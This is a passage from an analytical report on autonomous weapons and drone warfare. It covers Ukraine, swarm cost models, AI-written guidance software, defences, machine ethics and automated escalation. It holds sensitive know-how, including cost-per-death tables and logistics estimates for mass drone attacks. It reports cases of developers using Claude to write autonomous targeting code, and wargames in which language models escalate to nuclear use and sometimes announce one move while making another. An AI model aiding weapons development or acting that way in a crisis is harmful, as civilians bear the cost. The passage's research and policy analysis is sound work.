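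Bondar's study, published about nine months after the reported test, found that Ukraine had carried out only small-scale swarm experiments and that people still made the decisions to attack. This is consistent with a single secret test, but it suggests the army hadn't adopted the method. The technology is plausible because drones that could recognise soldiers and vehicles were already in use. The remaining step was to let the software attack without a pilot choosing the target.

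It is unclear whether these were the first such deaths. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link, but it did not confirm that the drones had killed anyone in that mode. Drones operating without a link leave no operator logs or live video, so there may be no evidence to settle the question.

If Kokhanovskyy's description is accurate, the weapon also raises a legal problem, because it kills everyone in an area without distinguishing fighters from a surrendering soldier, a medic or a farmer who has refused to leave.

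### When killing depends on money instead of manpower

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued since 2017 that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction because they don't need a person to supervise each one. A few people could launch 10,000 autonomous drones, whereas 10,000 soldiers with rifles need food, training and officers, and some may refuse to fire on a crowd. In *Slaughterbots* (2017), a short film that Russell helped to make, a salesman boasts that $25 million buys enough tiny drones to kill half a city. The film's drones recognise faces, so their buyer can choose whom to kill and leave buildings intact.

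Zachary Kallenborn, a US national security researcher, reached a similar conclusion in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020). He argued that armed, fully autonomous drone swarms have the two features that set weapons of mass destruction apart: they can cause mass harm, and they lack the control needed to ensure they don't harm civilians.

Ukraine's attack on Russian airbases in June 2025 shows how manpower limits drones today. Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 drones deep into Russia in lorries and flew them at parked bombers. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation used a corresponding number of operators. At that ratio, an attack with 10,000 drones at once would need 10,000 operators. A force with 100 operators, each making two flights an hour, would take 50 hours to fly that many drones, and after the first hour most people would have taken shelter.

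For an autonomous attack, the expected deaths are:

deaths = drones launched × share that get past defences × hit rate × deaths per hit

Suppose an attacker launches 10,000 drones at $600 each, or $6 million in total, and half of the hits kill someone. The rates below are invented to show how much the result depends on them.

| Target | Get past defences | Hit rate | Deaths | Cost per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
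| Unprepared city | 80% | 60% | 2,400 | $2,500 |
| Some defences | 40% | 40% | 800 | $7,500 |
| Strong defences and good cover | 5% | 20% | 50 | $120,000 |

The attack in the first row would be among the deadliest on civilians in any recent war. The last would be terrible but far from mass destruction. Both would cost $6 million, about the price of three Tomahawks, but the first would kill 48 times as many people, so most of the disagreement about swarms is about which row is realistic.

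Besides money, the attacker needs labour and transport. If each of 10,000 drones takes an hour to assemble and arm, 50 people working full time would need five weeks. At three kilograms each, the drones would fill at least a couple of lorries. The police would have many chances to discover a terrorist group preparing such an attack. A state would have much less trouble, since Ukraine produced 10,000 drones in less than two days, on average, in 2024.

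Real swarms are still small. The largest V2U groups that CSIS describes have six or seven drones. Their appearance and behaviour suggest that they may recognise one another by markings painted on their wings. Mass attacks don't need coordination, but they waste drones without it. If five drones each pick one of five soldiers at random, they attack an average of only 3.4 soldiers because some drones pick the same one.

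Drones with human pilots already kill on a huge scale. Ukraine reports that a drone force that relies heavily on pilots caused 302,000 casualties in ten months. Autonomy may add relatively little to the killing power of a country that can train pilots by the thousand. It would make a much bigger difference to a government or armed group that has money but few people willing to fight.

### Who can write the software

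Small groups can already buy the motors, cameras and batteries for a drone. Writing the guidance software used to require scarce engineers, but AI models can now do part of their work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a group of developers in Russia, probably freelancers, who used the company's Claude models to write software for an autonomous swarm of first-person-view (FPV) drones.

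The group started in May 2026 and used Claude to write code for coordinating the drones, steering them to a target by camera and giving the command to detonate. A small language model on each drone would decide whether to attack, observe or return. The developers trained an image classifier on Ukrainian combat footage to separate "enemy" from "friendly", and the list of possible targets included a "person" class. The design let the drones select people as targets and detonate without anyone's approval.

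The developers tested the system in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic doesn't report that a swarm ever flew. Anthropic considers them a small freelance team with ties to a regional university, not part of the Russian state, and could not verify their claims of government funding. It banned their accounts.

This is good evidence that a small team can attempt a project that once needed a defence company. It is weaker evidence that AI lets beginners do so, because Anthropic says the developers in its weapons cases already had relevant expertise and access to hardware. Nobody knows how far the Russian team would have got without Claude. Much of what the team needed was already available, since Ukrainian companies also build their guidance from open-source software.

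In a second case from the same investigation, a cell in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude to write, research and review guidance software for rockets. The cell test-fired a rocket, and the test seems to have failed, because within hours the cell was asking Claude why. The cell had also built simulation tools that work offline, so it could still use them after its accounts were banned.

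Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that models had been noticeably worse at improving drone and missile software a year earlier, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) measured this skill directly. Each model had to write code to guide a simulated drone into a vehicle 300 to 450 metres away, using a camera and basic motion and height sensors but no GPS. The vehicle was marked only in the first video frame. After each of 12 launches, the model saw the results and could improve its code.

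Claude Opus 5 did best. Its code hit a parked, brightly coloured car in 80% of simulated launches and a moving one in 47%. Code from Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, hit them in 15% and 1.6%. These averages include early attempts, so the final versions of the code were probably better. But simulations leave out many of the problems that make real hardware fail. Kimi K3's low scores still matter because no company can ban someone from using a model on their own computer, and downloadable models keep improving.

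### Defences against drones

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, answered Russell's film in *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"* (2017). He argued that armed forces develop countermeasures to every weapon and were already working on ways to jam, shoot down and catch small drones. He wrote that even chicken wire could stop the tiny drones in the film, and that defenders could add more layers if larger drones blew holes in it. He thought the costs heavily favoured someone defending a fixed place.

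Nine years later, the war in Ukraine supports part of this. Both armies hang nets over supply roads, jam radio links and send interceptor drones after attacking drones. In August 2025 the US company Epirus said its microwave weapon had disabled 49 drones with a single pulse. Such a weapon damages electronics directly, so it could work on drones that have no radio link, but it protects only a small area.

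Defenders can also make targets harder to recognise. In Anthropic's simulations, Opus 5's success rate fell to 8% when the moving vehicle had dull colours, and no model consistently hit vehicles that were camouflaged, took evasive action or were surrounded by decoys. If thousands of drones run the same software, a disguise that works against one may work against all of them, whereas human pilots are less likely to make identical mistakes.

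But defences have not made the front safe, even though Ukraine and Russia have spent years and billions of dollars on them. Rushton reports that, according to Ukraine's military, the zone in which drones can kill now extends up to 20 kilometres and Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults. RSIS expects countering the longer-range drones to require new and costly strategies.

Price can also favour the attacker. If an interceptor costs $2,000, stopping 10,000 drones costs at least $20 million, more than three times what the drones cost. A rich country may pay that to protect an airbase or a parliament, but it can't put nets and interceptors around every school, market and bus stop. Scharre's argument is therefore much stronger for fixed military sites than for people in a city.

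### One small warhead instead of many shells

Accurate drones could also make war less destructive. A standard 155 mm artillery shell carries roughly 7 to 11 kilograms of explosive, and gunners may have to fire dozens to destroy one small position. If destroying a position in a village took 40 shells with 8 kilograms each, they would set off 320 kilograms of explosive in and around the village. Two drones carrying 2 kilograms each could destroy the same position with 4 kilograms and leave most of the houses standing.

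The saving depends on drones replacing shells, but armies in Ukraine often use the two together. Kateryna Mykhalko, director of a Ukrainian defence manufacturers' association, told Bondar that small drones can wear down the defences around a large target before artillery makes the decisive strike. Low prices also make more targets worth attacking. Many commanders will use a $600 drone against a single soldier crossing a field, though none would fire 40 shells at the same target.

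Drones may spare buildings, but they may also kill a larger share of the soldiers they hit. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Soldiers Are Increasingly Dying Instead of Being Wounded* cites commanders who say that up to 70% of Russian casualties are now killed. In many earlier wars, the share was roughly 25%. The Ukrainian state runs the outlet, and "up to" may describe the worst parts of the front. A rise is still plausible, because a drone can attack a wounded man again and the threat of more drones keeps rescuers away.

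### Attacks on civilians in Kherson

Russian forces have used the same precision to hunt civilians. The city of Kherson lies on the western bank of the Dnipro river, within easy range of small drones launched from the Russian-held bank. In May 2025 the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine found that Russian drone units had deliberately attacked civilians there since July 2024, killing almost 150. It concluded that the attacks amounted to murder as a crime against humanity.

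The pilots flew drones into people who were walking, cycling or driving, or dropped explosives on them. They also attacked ambulances, which kept some of the injured from getting help. By October 2025 the commission had found the same pattern in three regions, along more than 300 kilometres of the river. It found that the attacks had killed more than 200 civilians, injured about 2,000 and driven thousands of people from their homes. Russia denies targeting civilians.

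Better aim can reduce the harm from each strike, as expected, when the attacker wants to spare civilians. In Kherson, attackers who wanted to kill civilians used it to pick out one cyclist on an empty road. They mostly used short-range drones flown by people watching live video, so a person controlled each attack. Requiring human approval would not have protected the victims, because the attackers wanted to kill them.

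Terminal guidance could make such a campaign harder to resist by making jammers less effective, and jammers are one of the few protections an ambulance crew can carry. Full autonomy could also make the campaign harder to prosecute. The commission relied partly on drone videos that Russian channels had posted on Telegram, which showed that the pilots could see whom they were attacking. If a commander sent drones without radio links to attack anyone moving in those streets, there might be no such footage, and the commander could blame the deaths on the software.

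## What changes when machines replace soldiers

When an army sends drones and ground robots into battle instead of soldiers, fewer soldiers die. The switch may also change how the army treats civilians and prisoners, since a machine feels neither rage nor pity. It may also make leaders more willing to fight, because they expect to lose fewer of their own people. In the formula for civilian deaths, the army's conduct affects harm per strike, and its leaders' willingness to fight affects the chance of war.

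### Fewer soldiers in danger

The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in *Moral Predators* (2010) that armies have a duty to use drones when they can. He reasoned that a commander who orders someone to do something worthwhile should not expose them to a deadly risk that doesn't help achieve it. If a drone can do a job as well as a crewed aircraft, sending a pilot is wrong for the same reason as making someone defuse a bomb by hand when a robot is available. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes his view that drones only continue a long history of moving fighters further from their enemies.

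The duty applies only if the goal is just, because protecting an aggressor's soldiers mostly helps the aggression. The machine also has to do the job about as well as a person would. If a drone saves one pilot but its poorer view of the ground leads to three more civilian deaths, the army has moved the danger onto people who never agreed to bear it.

Ukraine's ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to Defence Ministry figures (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). People drive most of these robots by remote control. The robots carry ammunition, food and batteries to the front and bring the wounded back, because Russian FPV drones have made the last few kilometres so dangerous that ordinary vehicles can hardly drive there.

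Very little of this work is combat. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that in one brigade about 19 of every 20 robot tasks are supply runs or evacuations, and only 2% are combat. The brigade says robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations. Robots also let commanders keep attempting a rescue over ground where they could not keep sending human teams. One Ukrainian soldier was stuck near Russian positions for 33 days. Six robots sent to fetch him failed, and a seventh brought him back alive after a 64-kilometre mission.

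Nobody has published a good estimate of how many lives the robots save. If one in 200 of October's missions would otherwise have killed a soldier, the robots saved about 157 lives that month. The real figure could be much lower, because commanders would not have ordered some of those missions if people had to carry them out. Units also earn points for each successful mission, as they do for drone hits, so the mission count may be too high.

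The protection lasts only as long as the supply of robots. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"*, quotes a commander who says robots near Kupiansk now survive three or four missions, down from 12 to 15. If robots everywhere lasted only that long, October's missions would have used up about 9,000 of them, compared with about 2,300 at the earlier survival rate. Losses near Kupiansk are probably worse than average, but the trend is bad for an army that relies on robots.

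Russia may already have this problem. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 and that the losses are forcing Russia to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply runs again. But Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, points out that the Ukrainian General Staff's tally since 2022 is only 3,213.

Robots have also begun to replace soldiers in attacks, with mixed results. In 2024 Ukrainian commandos crossed the Black Sea to raid the Kinburn Spit, a Russian-held strip of land. In July 2026, Bidochko reports, an uncrewed boat landed a robot with a machine gun there instead of commandos. But when Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines without any soldiers, Russian drones defeated them, according to Axe (2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*).

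### Fear, anger and revenge

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argues that machines could also treat civilians better than soldiers do. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car approaching too fast may die if they wait to find out who is inside. A robot can wait because an army can accept losing it. Soldiers may also take out their anger on a village after a bomb kills their friends, or interpret everything as confirmation of what they already expect, as the crew of the Vincennes did. A robot has no anger and need not make that mistake.

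Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from a survey of American troops in Iraq that the US Army Surgeon General's office published in 2006:

| | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that civilians deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent civilian | 45% | 60% |
| Faced ethical situations where they did not know what to do | 28% | 31% |

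About 10% of the troops said they had mistreated civilians, which in this survey meant hitting or kicking someone or damaging property unnecessarily. Seventeen percent agreed that all civilians should be treated as insurgents. Angry troops were about twice as likely to behave unethically as those with little anger, and troops who had lost a member of their team also committed more violations.

The link with anger supports Arkin's account of why soldiers mistreat people, although the survey can't prove that anger was the cause. The survey's main limitation is that it measures how often soldiers fail, but not how often robots would. No published study compares autonomous weapons with soldiers in similar situations, and Arkin called his laboratory's work very preliminary. He listed distinguishing fighters from civilians among the "daunting problems" still to solve.

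More evidence exists on how people behave when they fight from a safe distance. The crew behind the 2021 Kabul strike and the Russian pilots who hunted civilians in Kherson were in no danger from the people they killed. Arkin worried about this too, and cites research suggesting that distance makes killing easier because people can avoid thinking about their victims. So removing the danger doesn't reliably make people behave better. Arkin proposed taking the decision away from the person as well, which these cases don't test.

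Many killings of civilians also have nothing to do with a soldier's emotions. Arkin quotes a list of motives that includes genocide, punishing a population and killing because it helps win the war. These are usually the motives of the people who give the orders. Arkin is right that a robot does not think this way, but it can still carry out a massacre that they order.

### Mercy and unlawful orders

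Critics reply to Arkin that removing the soldier also removes mercy. In May 2023, a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut pleaded by gestures with the operators of a Ukrainian drone overhead, who were watching by video. They dropped a note telling him to follow the drone if he wanted to surrender, and he followed it to the Ukrainian lines.

The case shows that people can be merciful even when they operate a weapon remotely, since those who spared him were nowhere near the trench. To spare him, an autonomous drone would have needed software that recognised his gestures as surrender. The law forbids attacking someone who has clearly surrendered, so a lawful weapon would need this ability. Soldiers sometimes also show mercy to enemies whom the law allows them to kill. Developers could program a weapon to spare some of these enemies, but an army that wants to win has little reason to ask for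 this.

Arkin cites interviews that may indicate how common such restraint is. Of 400 American soldiers of the Second World War, only 15% had fired at the enemy, although 80% had the opportunity. He took this as evidence that it is hard to make people fight, but it could also mean that many people avoid killing when they can. The evidence for either reading is weak, because historians have since questioned whether the interviewer, S.L.A. Marshall, collected the figures systematically. Some of the men may also have just been taking cover.

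Another safeguard is that soldiers can refuse orders. They have a legal duty to refuse clearly criminal ones, and some have done so. At My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, American troops killed hundreds of unarmed villagers. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the troops and a group of fleeing villagers, told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked, and had the villagers flown out. In Moscow in August 1991, a special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempted coup collapsed.

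But this safeguard is unreliable. At My Lai, most of the soldiers who were ordered to kill obeyed. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, and other units killed at least several hundred people.

Software can block an order to attack a hospital by checking the target against a list, even when angry or exhausted soldiers would carry out the order. But the leader who wants to bomb the hospital may also control the list. An engineer can remove a rule from every drone in the fleet in an afternoon, whereas a government that wants thousands of soldiers to commit a crime has to persuade or frighten them.

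Machines would also reduce the number of people who can refuse an order. Suppose an illegal order needs 500 soldiers, each with an independent 1% chance of refusing. The chance that all 500 obey is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. If ten people can carry out the order with autonomous drones instead, the chance that all ten obey is about 90%. In reality, soldiers influence one another, and one refusal rarely stops an operation. But a refusal can still slow the operation or create a witness, which matters most when a government wants to use force against its own people.

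### When a leader decides to attack

Casualties among their own troops are one reason why leaders avoid wars. In a very simple model, a leader attacks when:

chance of success × value of winning > expected loss

Suppose a leader puts the value of winning at 100 points. The leader then adds up the expected losses on the same scale, including the political damage from soldiers' deaths:

| | Sending soldiers | Sending machines |
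|---|---|---|
| Deaths among own troops | 40 | 5 |
| Equipment and money | 10 | 15 |
| Enemy retaliation | 10 | 10 |
| Expected loss | 60 | 30 |
| Chance of success needed | 60% | 30% |

A leader who expects a 50% chance of success would not attack if soldiers had to do the fighting, but would attack with machines. The 50% figure is invented, but whatever the numbers, lowering the expected loss also lowers the chance of success a leader needs to justify an attack.

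But if the enemy also has cheap drones, and they cut the attacker's chance of success from 50% to 25%, the expected gain falls to 25 points and the attack is no longer worthwhile. So in this model, the machines cause the most additional wars when only one side has them.

Countries can negotiate instead of fighting, but agreement is harder to reach when they expect smaller losses from war. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, explain this using the bargaining range, the set of agreements that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 points, and each optimistically believes it has a 60% chance of winning a war. If each would also suffer losses worth 20 points, each expects to get 40 from fighting, so both prefer to split the territory 50-50. If machines cut those losses to 5 points and the countries remain equally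 optimistic, each expects 55 from fighting, and no division of 100 points can give them both that much.

### Public support for drone strikes

In democracies, the political pressure leaders face over soldiers' deaths comes largely from voters. The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps described a moral hazard in which people who bear none of the risk of a war have less reason to oppose it.

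In *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015), Schulzke and Walsh tested whether using drones makes people more willing to support force. More than 3,000 Americans each read about a fictional conflict, and the researchers randomly varied whether the United States would use drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops. They also varied the goal, such as fighting terrorists or stopping an aggressive country. Drones increased support whatever the goal, but the effect was fairly small, about as large as the usual difference between men's and women's support for force. The researchers concluded that it would rarely change whether most people supported using force.

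A small effect can matter when opinion is closely divided. If drones raised support for a war by five points, they would turn 47% support into a majority, but 30% support would still be well short of one. The participants were reacting to a few paragraphs of text. In an actual war, people see photographs and funerals of the dead, so the political difference between using drones and sending soldiers could be larger.

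Two incidents over Bosnia in 1995 suggest that the public pays less attention when a drone is shot down than when a pilot is. Serb forces shot down the American pilot Scott O'Grady, who hid for six days before his rescue and became a major news story. A Predator drone was also shot down over Bosnia that August, and hardly anyone noticed, according to Walsh and Schulzke.

Leaders may also care about casualties more than voters do, and they often use drones without asking the public. The United States carried out drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia without being a declared party to the conflicts there. Walsh and Schulzke report that strikes in Pakistan rose from a maximum of four a year before 2008 to about 120 in 2010. Drones made this campaign possible, which fits the moral hazard argument, since the United States would hardly have sent ground troops on 120 raids into Pakistan. But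 policy determined the number of strikes. The United States had owned armed drones for years before the increase, which followed a 2008 decision to allow attacks on unidentified people who behaved like militants. By 2012 the number had fallen to 48.

### Whether cheap threats can prevent wars

Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that cheap force could also prevent some fighting. Strategists have traditionally believed that a threat is most convincing when making it requires a sacrifice. A country that sends 50,000 soldiers to a border shows that it cares, because a bluffing country would not pay to send them. By this logic, a drone is a poor way to make a threat, but Zegart (2014) was already questioning that logic.

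Her later article, *Cheap fights, credible threats*, describes three advantages of drones. A country can keep them flying for years without exhausting its soldiers or its voters. They make it more certain that particular people will be punished, which may affect an enemy leader more than the prospect of a large but unlikely war. They also change how heavily fighting burdens each side, so the other side may run out of patience first. She also expected new drones to survive much better in defended airspace, according to Stanford University's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*.

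In the model above, suppose a government wants to seize an island worth 50 points. A rival threatens an invasion in which the government would lose 200 points, but the government thinks there is only a 10% chance that the rival would accept the casualties. Its expected loss is 20 points, so it takes the island. Now suppose the rival instead threatens drone strikes in which the government would lose 100 points, and the chance that it carries them out is 60%. The expected loss is then 60 points, which is more than the island is worth.

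Zegart surveyed 259 foreign military officers and found that they considered costly threats less credible than the theory assumes. The survey is useful evidence of how officers think, but it doesn't show that drones have changed any government's decisions. Relying on cheap drones may also suggest that a country doesn't care very much and will give up when the drones stop working. The war in Iran is a reason for caution, though it involved far more than drones. Nine months of air attacks, with few American deaths compared with an invasion, had not made Iran stop attacking ships.

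### Shooting down a drone or a crewed aircraft

Machines may make it easier for two countries already in a crisis to step back. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

The two incidents differed in other ways, so Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, set up a fairer comparison. He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly divided them into seven teams. Each team played American air planners and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a crisis between two fictional countries. Katunia had shot down an American surveillance aircraft flying over its neighbour Dakastan, a US ally. For four teams, the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three had the same scenario,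 except that the aircraft was an MC-12 and its crew of four had died.

None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, but all three that lost a crew did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, this exact split would have occurred by chance one time in 35. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts or a show of force. Two of the three crewed-aircraft teams also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

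The discussions help explain the difference. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator". In a team that had lost a crew, an army colonel said, "The gloves are off." But players mostly discussed practical matters. Although the teams that had lost a drone worried about looking weak, they thought strikes would start a war over a replaceable machine.

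Because the crew died in one version of the wargame, its results can't separate the effect of the deaths from the effect of the aircraft type. Lin-Greenberg therefore also surveyed 158 US military officers, using versions in which the pilot died, was captured or was rescued. The officers chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

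A real case from 2019 is consistent with this. Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million, and President Trump said it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead of air strikes.

All the players were on the American side, and Lin-Greenberg told Military Times (*Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?*, 2019) that Chinese or Russian officers might react differently. Other players in his research sometimes preferred to send a crewed bomber because it showed "skin in the game", a traditional view that Zegart disputes. Many teams asked for both crewed aircraft and drones. A country might also lose patience after losing its tenth drone, especially if it has few left.

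Restraint can create a further problem, because countries that expect no serious response may shoot down more drones, as Lin-Greenberg found in another wargame. He now expects more frequent but generally less intense conflicts, according to *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's account of a talk on his later book. In the book itself, he writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", as Space Daily reports.

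Replacing soldiers with machines could make major wars more or less likely, depending on whether it raises the number of incidents by a larger factor than it lowers the chance that each one starts a war. Suppose crewed aircraft lead to ten incidents a year between two rivals, each with a 2% chance of starting a war. If drones raise the number of incidents to 30 but cut the chance to 0.5%, the expected number of wars falls from 0.2 to 0.15 a year. With 50 incidents, it would rise to 0.25. No one has measured the number of incidents or the chance of escalation well enough to say which case is closer to reality.

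### From piloted drones to autonomous weapons

Nearly all of this evidence comes from machines that a person controls, and some of it is more relevant than the rest to weapons that choose their own targets.

The protection of soldiers should carry over almost completely to autonomous weapons, and autonomy could extend it. Pilots of short-range drones work close enough to the front for the enemy to hunt them, and an army with autonomous drones would need fewer pilots there. Simpson and Müller (2015) argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that autonomous weapons are permissible if they distribute the risks of war fairly, and that some would do so. Strawser doesn't take his argument that far. He told UConn Today, in *Zeroing in on Drones*, that a morally responsible person needs to be involved in the decision to strike.

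The findings on public support probably apply in part to autonomous weapons. Voters would still see no deaths among their own soldiers, so leaders would still find it politically easier to use force, and the threshold in the model would fall by at least as much. But participants in Schulzke and Walsh's experiments were judging drones with human pilots, and some might object to a machine that selects its own targets.

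Zegart's argument is harder to extend to autonomous weapons. A threat works only if the enemy believes that giving in will stop the punishment. A government can order its pilots home, but it can't recall drones that have no radio link. An enemy that expects attacks either way has less reason to give in. Autonomous weapons that stay in contact with their operators would avoid this problem.

Lin-Greenberg's result should hold when someone shoots down an autonomous drone, since nobody on board would die. We can infer much less from it about an autonomous drone that attacks first. If one sank a patrol boat by mistake, the other country would have lost sailors, much as the teams that wanted to retaliate had lost people. Its leaders would also have to decide whether to believe that nobody had ordered the attack, perhaps while their own automated defences were already responding.

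The evidence from piloted drones applies least to autonomous weapons when it concerns conduct. People operating drones have committed murder from a safe distance and have also accepted surrenders. An autonomous weapon would do neither on its own initiative, so its behaviour would depend on how well its software works and what its owners want. Arkin's case is therefore most convincing for an army that tries to obey the law but whose soldiers sometimes break it. If an army wants to kill civilians, soldiers who disobey may be the only protection those civilians have.

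## How automated reactions could widen a war

The players in Lin-Greenberg's wargame had half an hour to respond to a lost aircraft, and the teams that had lost a drone used that time to discuss air strikes and decide against them. Automated defences could react within seconds, before anyone could discuss what had happened. If the other side's defences were automated too, one mistake could make the conflict more violent or spread it to new areas without any leader choosing to escalate.

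### A loop between two defence systems

Suppose warships from two rival countries are patrolling the same strait during a crisis, and both have switched their defences to automatic.

1. The first ship's radar picks up a flock of birds. Its software classifies them as an attack drone and fires an interceptor.
2. The second ship detects the launch. Its software can't tell that the target is a flock of birds, so it fires two missiles at the first ship.
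3. The first ship is now really under attack. It sends the second ship's position to nearby drones and a battery on the coast, and they all fire.
4. Other ships from the second country detect this and attack the coastal battery.

All this could take two minutes. By the time the first reports reached the two capitals, both governments would have genuine recordings of the other side shooting at their forces, and perhaps dead sailors. Nobody would yet have looked at the few seconds of radar data that showed the birds.

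After the first mistake, every system may have worked as intended. Testing might not reveal the problem, because each navy can test its own software but not its enemy's. The digital-rights group EFF says the interactions between such systems are impossible to model and calls them the greatest risk of military AI.

Whether the exchange grows depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose it starts with 10 shots, and each reaction is a fixed multiple of the one before. If leaders need 30 minutes to find out what happened, systems that react every ten minutes will react three times before then, while systems that react every minute will react 30 times.

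| Size of each reaction compared with the last | Shots in the 3rd reaction | Shots in the 30th reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times | 5 | fewer than 1 |
| The same | 10 | 10 |
| 1.2 times | 17 | 2,374 |

If the exchange is already growing, faster reactions let it grow larger before people can step in. Speed alone doesn't make it grow, and in the first row faster reactions only make it die out sooner. No fleet in a strait has 2,374 missiles, so a real exchange would end earlier, when the launchers were empty.

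The two sides can also react differently. If one fires 1.5 times as many shots as it receives and the other only 0.6 times as many, each pair of reactions multiplies the number of shots by 0.9, and the exchange dies out. One cautious side can therefore end the loop, but only by firing fewer shots than it receives. Few commanders would program their defences to do that if they thought the attack might be deliberate.

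### Flash crashes and flash wars

Paul Scharre calls such a runaway exchange a "flash war". In a 2018 article for *Foreign Policy*, he compared it to a flash crash, in which trading programs react to one another and prices collapse within minutes.

The best-known flash crash happened on 6 May 2010. An automated program began selling about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures for an American fund. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, while many traders withdrew from the falling market. The Dow Jones index lost about 600 points in five minutes, then regained most of them within half an hour.

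The recovery began after the Chicago futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. Stock exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, and regulators added more of these automatic pauses, known as circuit breakers. Scharre argues that battlefields have no equivalent to either safeguard. Nobody can pause both sides at once or undo a missile strike.

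The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania argues that human involvement may only delay escalation unless there is a way to halt it on all sides. For example, a captain who switches off the ship's automated guns to think may lose the ship if the enemy's guns keep firing.

The analogy with automated trading is weaker on speed. A trading program can buy and sell thousands of times a second, but weapons have to travel. A cruise missile flying at 900 km/h takes 40 minutes to cover 600 kilometres, and a warship takes about 11 hours. Leaders could use that time to telephone one another. Jamming and cyberattacks are much faster, and so is shooting between forces already close together. A flash war is therefore most plausible between ships in the same strait or drones over the same border.

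Armed forces have also used automatic air defences since the 1980s without any known flash war. This is somewhat reassuring, but rivals have rarely pointed such systems at each other during a crisis, so there have been few real tests, though there will probably be more. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre said that armed forces facing a faster opponent "have to go faster to keep up".

Automated weapons could shoot for a few minutes and kill a country's sailors, and its leaders could then choose to fight a longer war because of those deaths. This is a more realistic danger than machines fighting a whole war before anyone notices.

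### What happened in RAND's wargame

In 2020 RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, an exploratory study that included a wargame with AI and autonomous systems. In the wargame, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

The players also put their systems on different autonomous settings during the conflict to signal resolve and commitment. A navy that switches its defences to automatic tells its enemy that nobody will hesitate before shooting back. This may deter a deliberate attack, but it also removes the person who might have noticed that the system had mistaken a flock of birds for a drone.

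RAND expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict. For example, a captain might turn a ship away slowly to show that he wants to stop fighting. An enemy officer might understand this, while software might register only a target changing course. Scharre raised a similar concern in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, asking how anyone would end a war fought at superhuman speed.

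The study suggests that crewed systems may deter enemies better than uncrewed ones, but that allies may not see a switch to uncrewed systems as a weaker commitment. These findings are less consistent with the previous section's evidence on crewed and uncrewed aircraft. A single wargame can show that unintended escalation is possible, but not how likely it is.

### Language models as leaders in a crisis

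AI could also widen a war more slowly, by giving leaders bad advice. Researchers have studied this by having large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make the decisions in simulated crises.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues had language models play invented countries. Most models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern. Some started arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. That year, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted with details of the scenario. Both studies used models that are now very old.

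Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games, which lasted 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose what to announce and what to actually do, which could be different. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and occasionally an "accident" replaced a model's choice with a more violent one.

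At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game, and both did so in 95% of them. Actual use was less common but still frequent:

| Share of each model's games in which it reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| A threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
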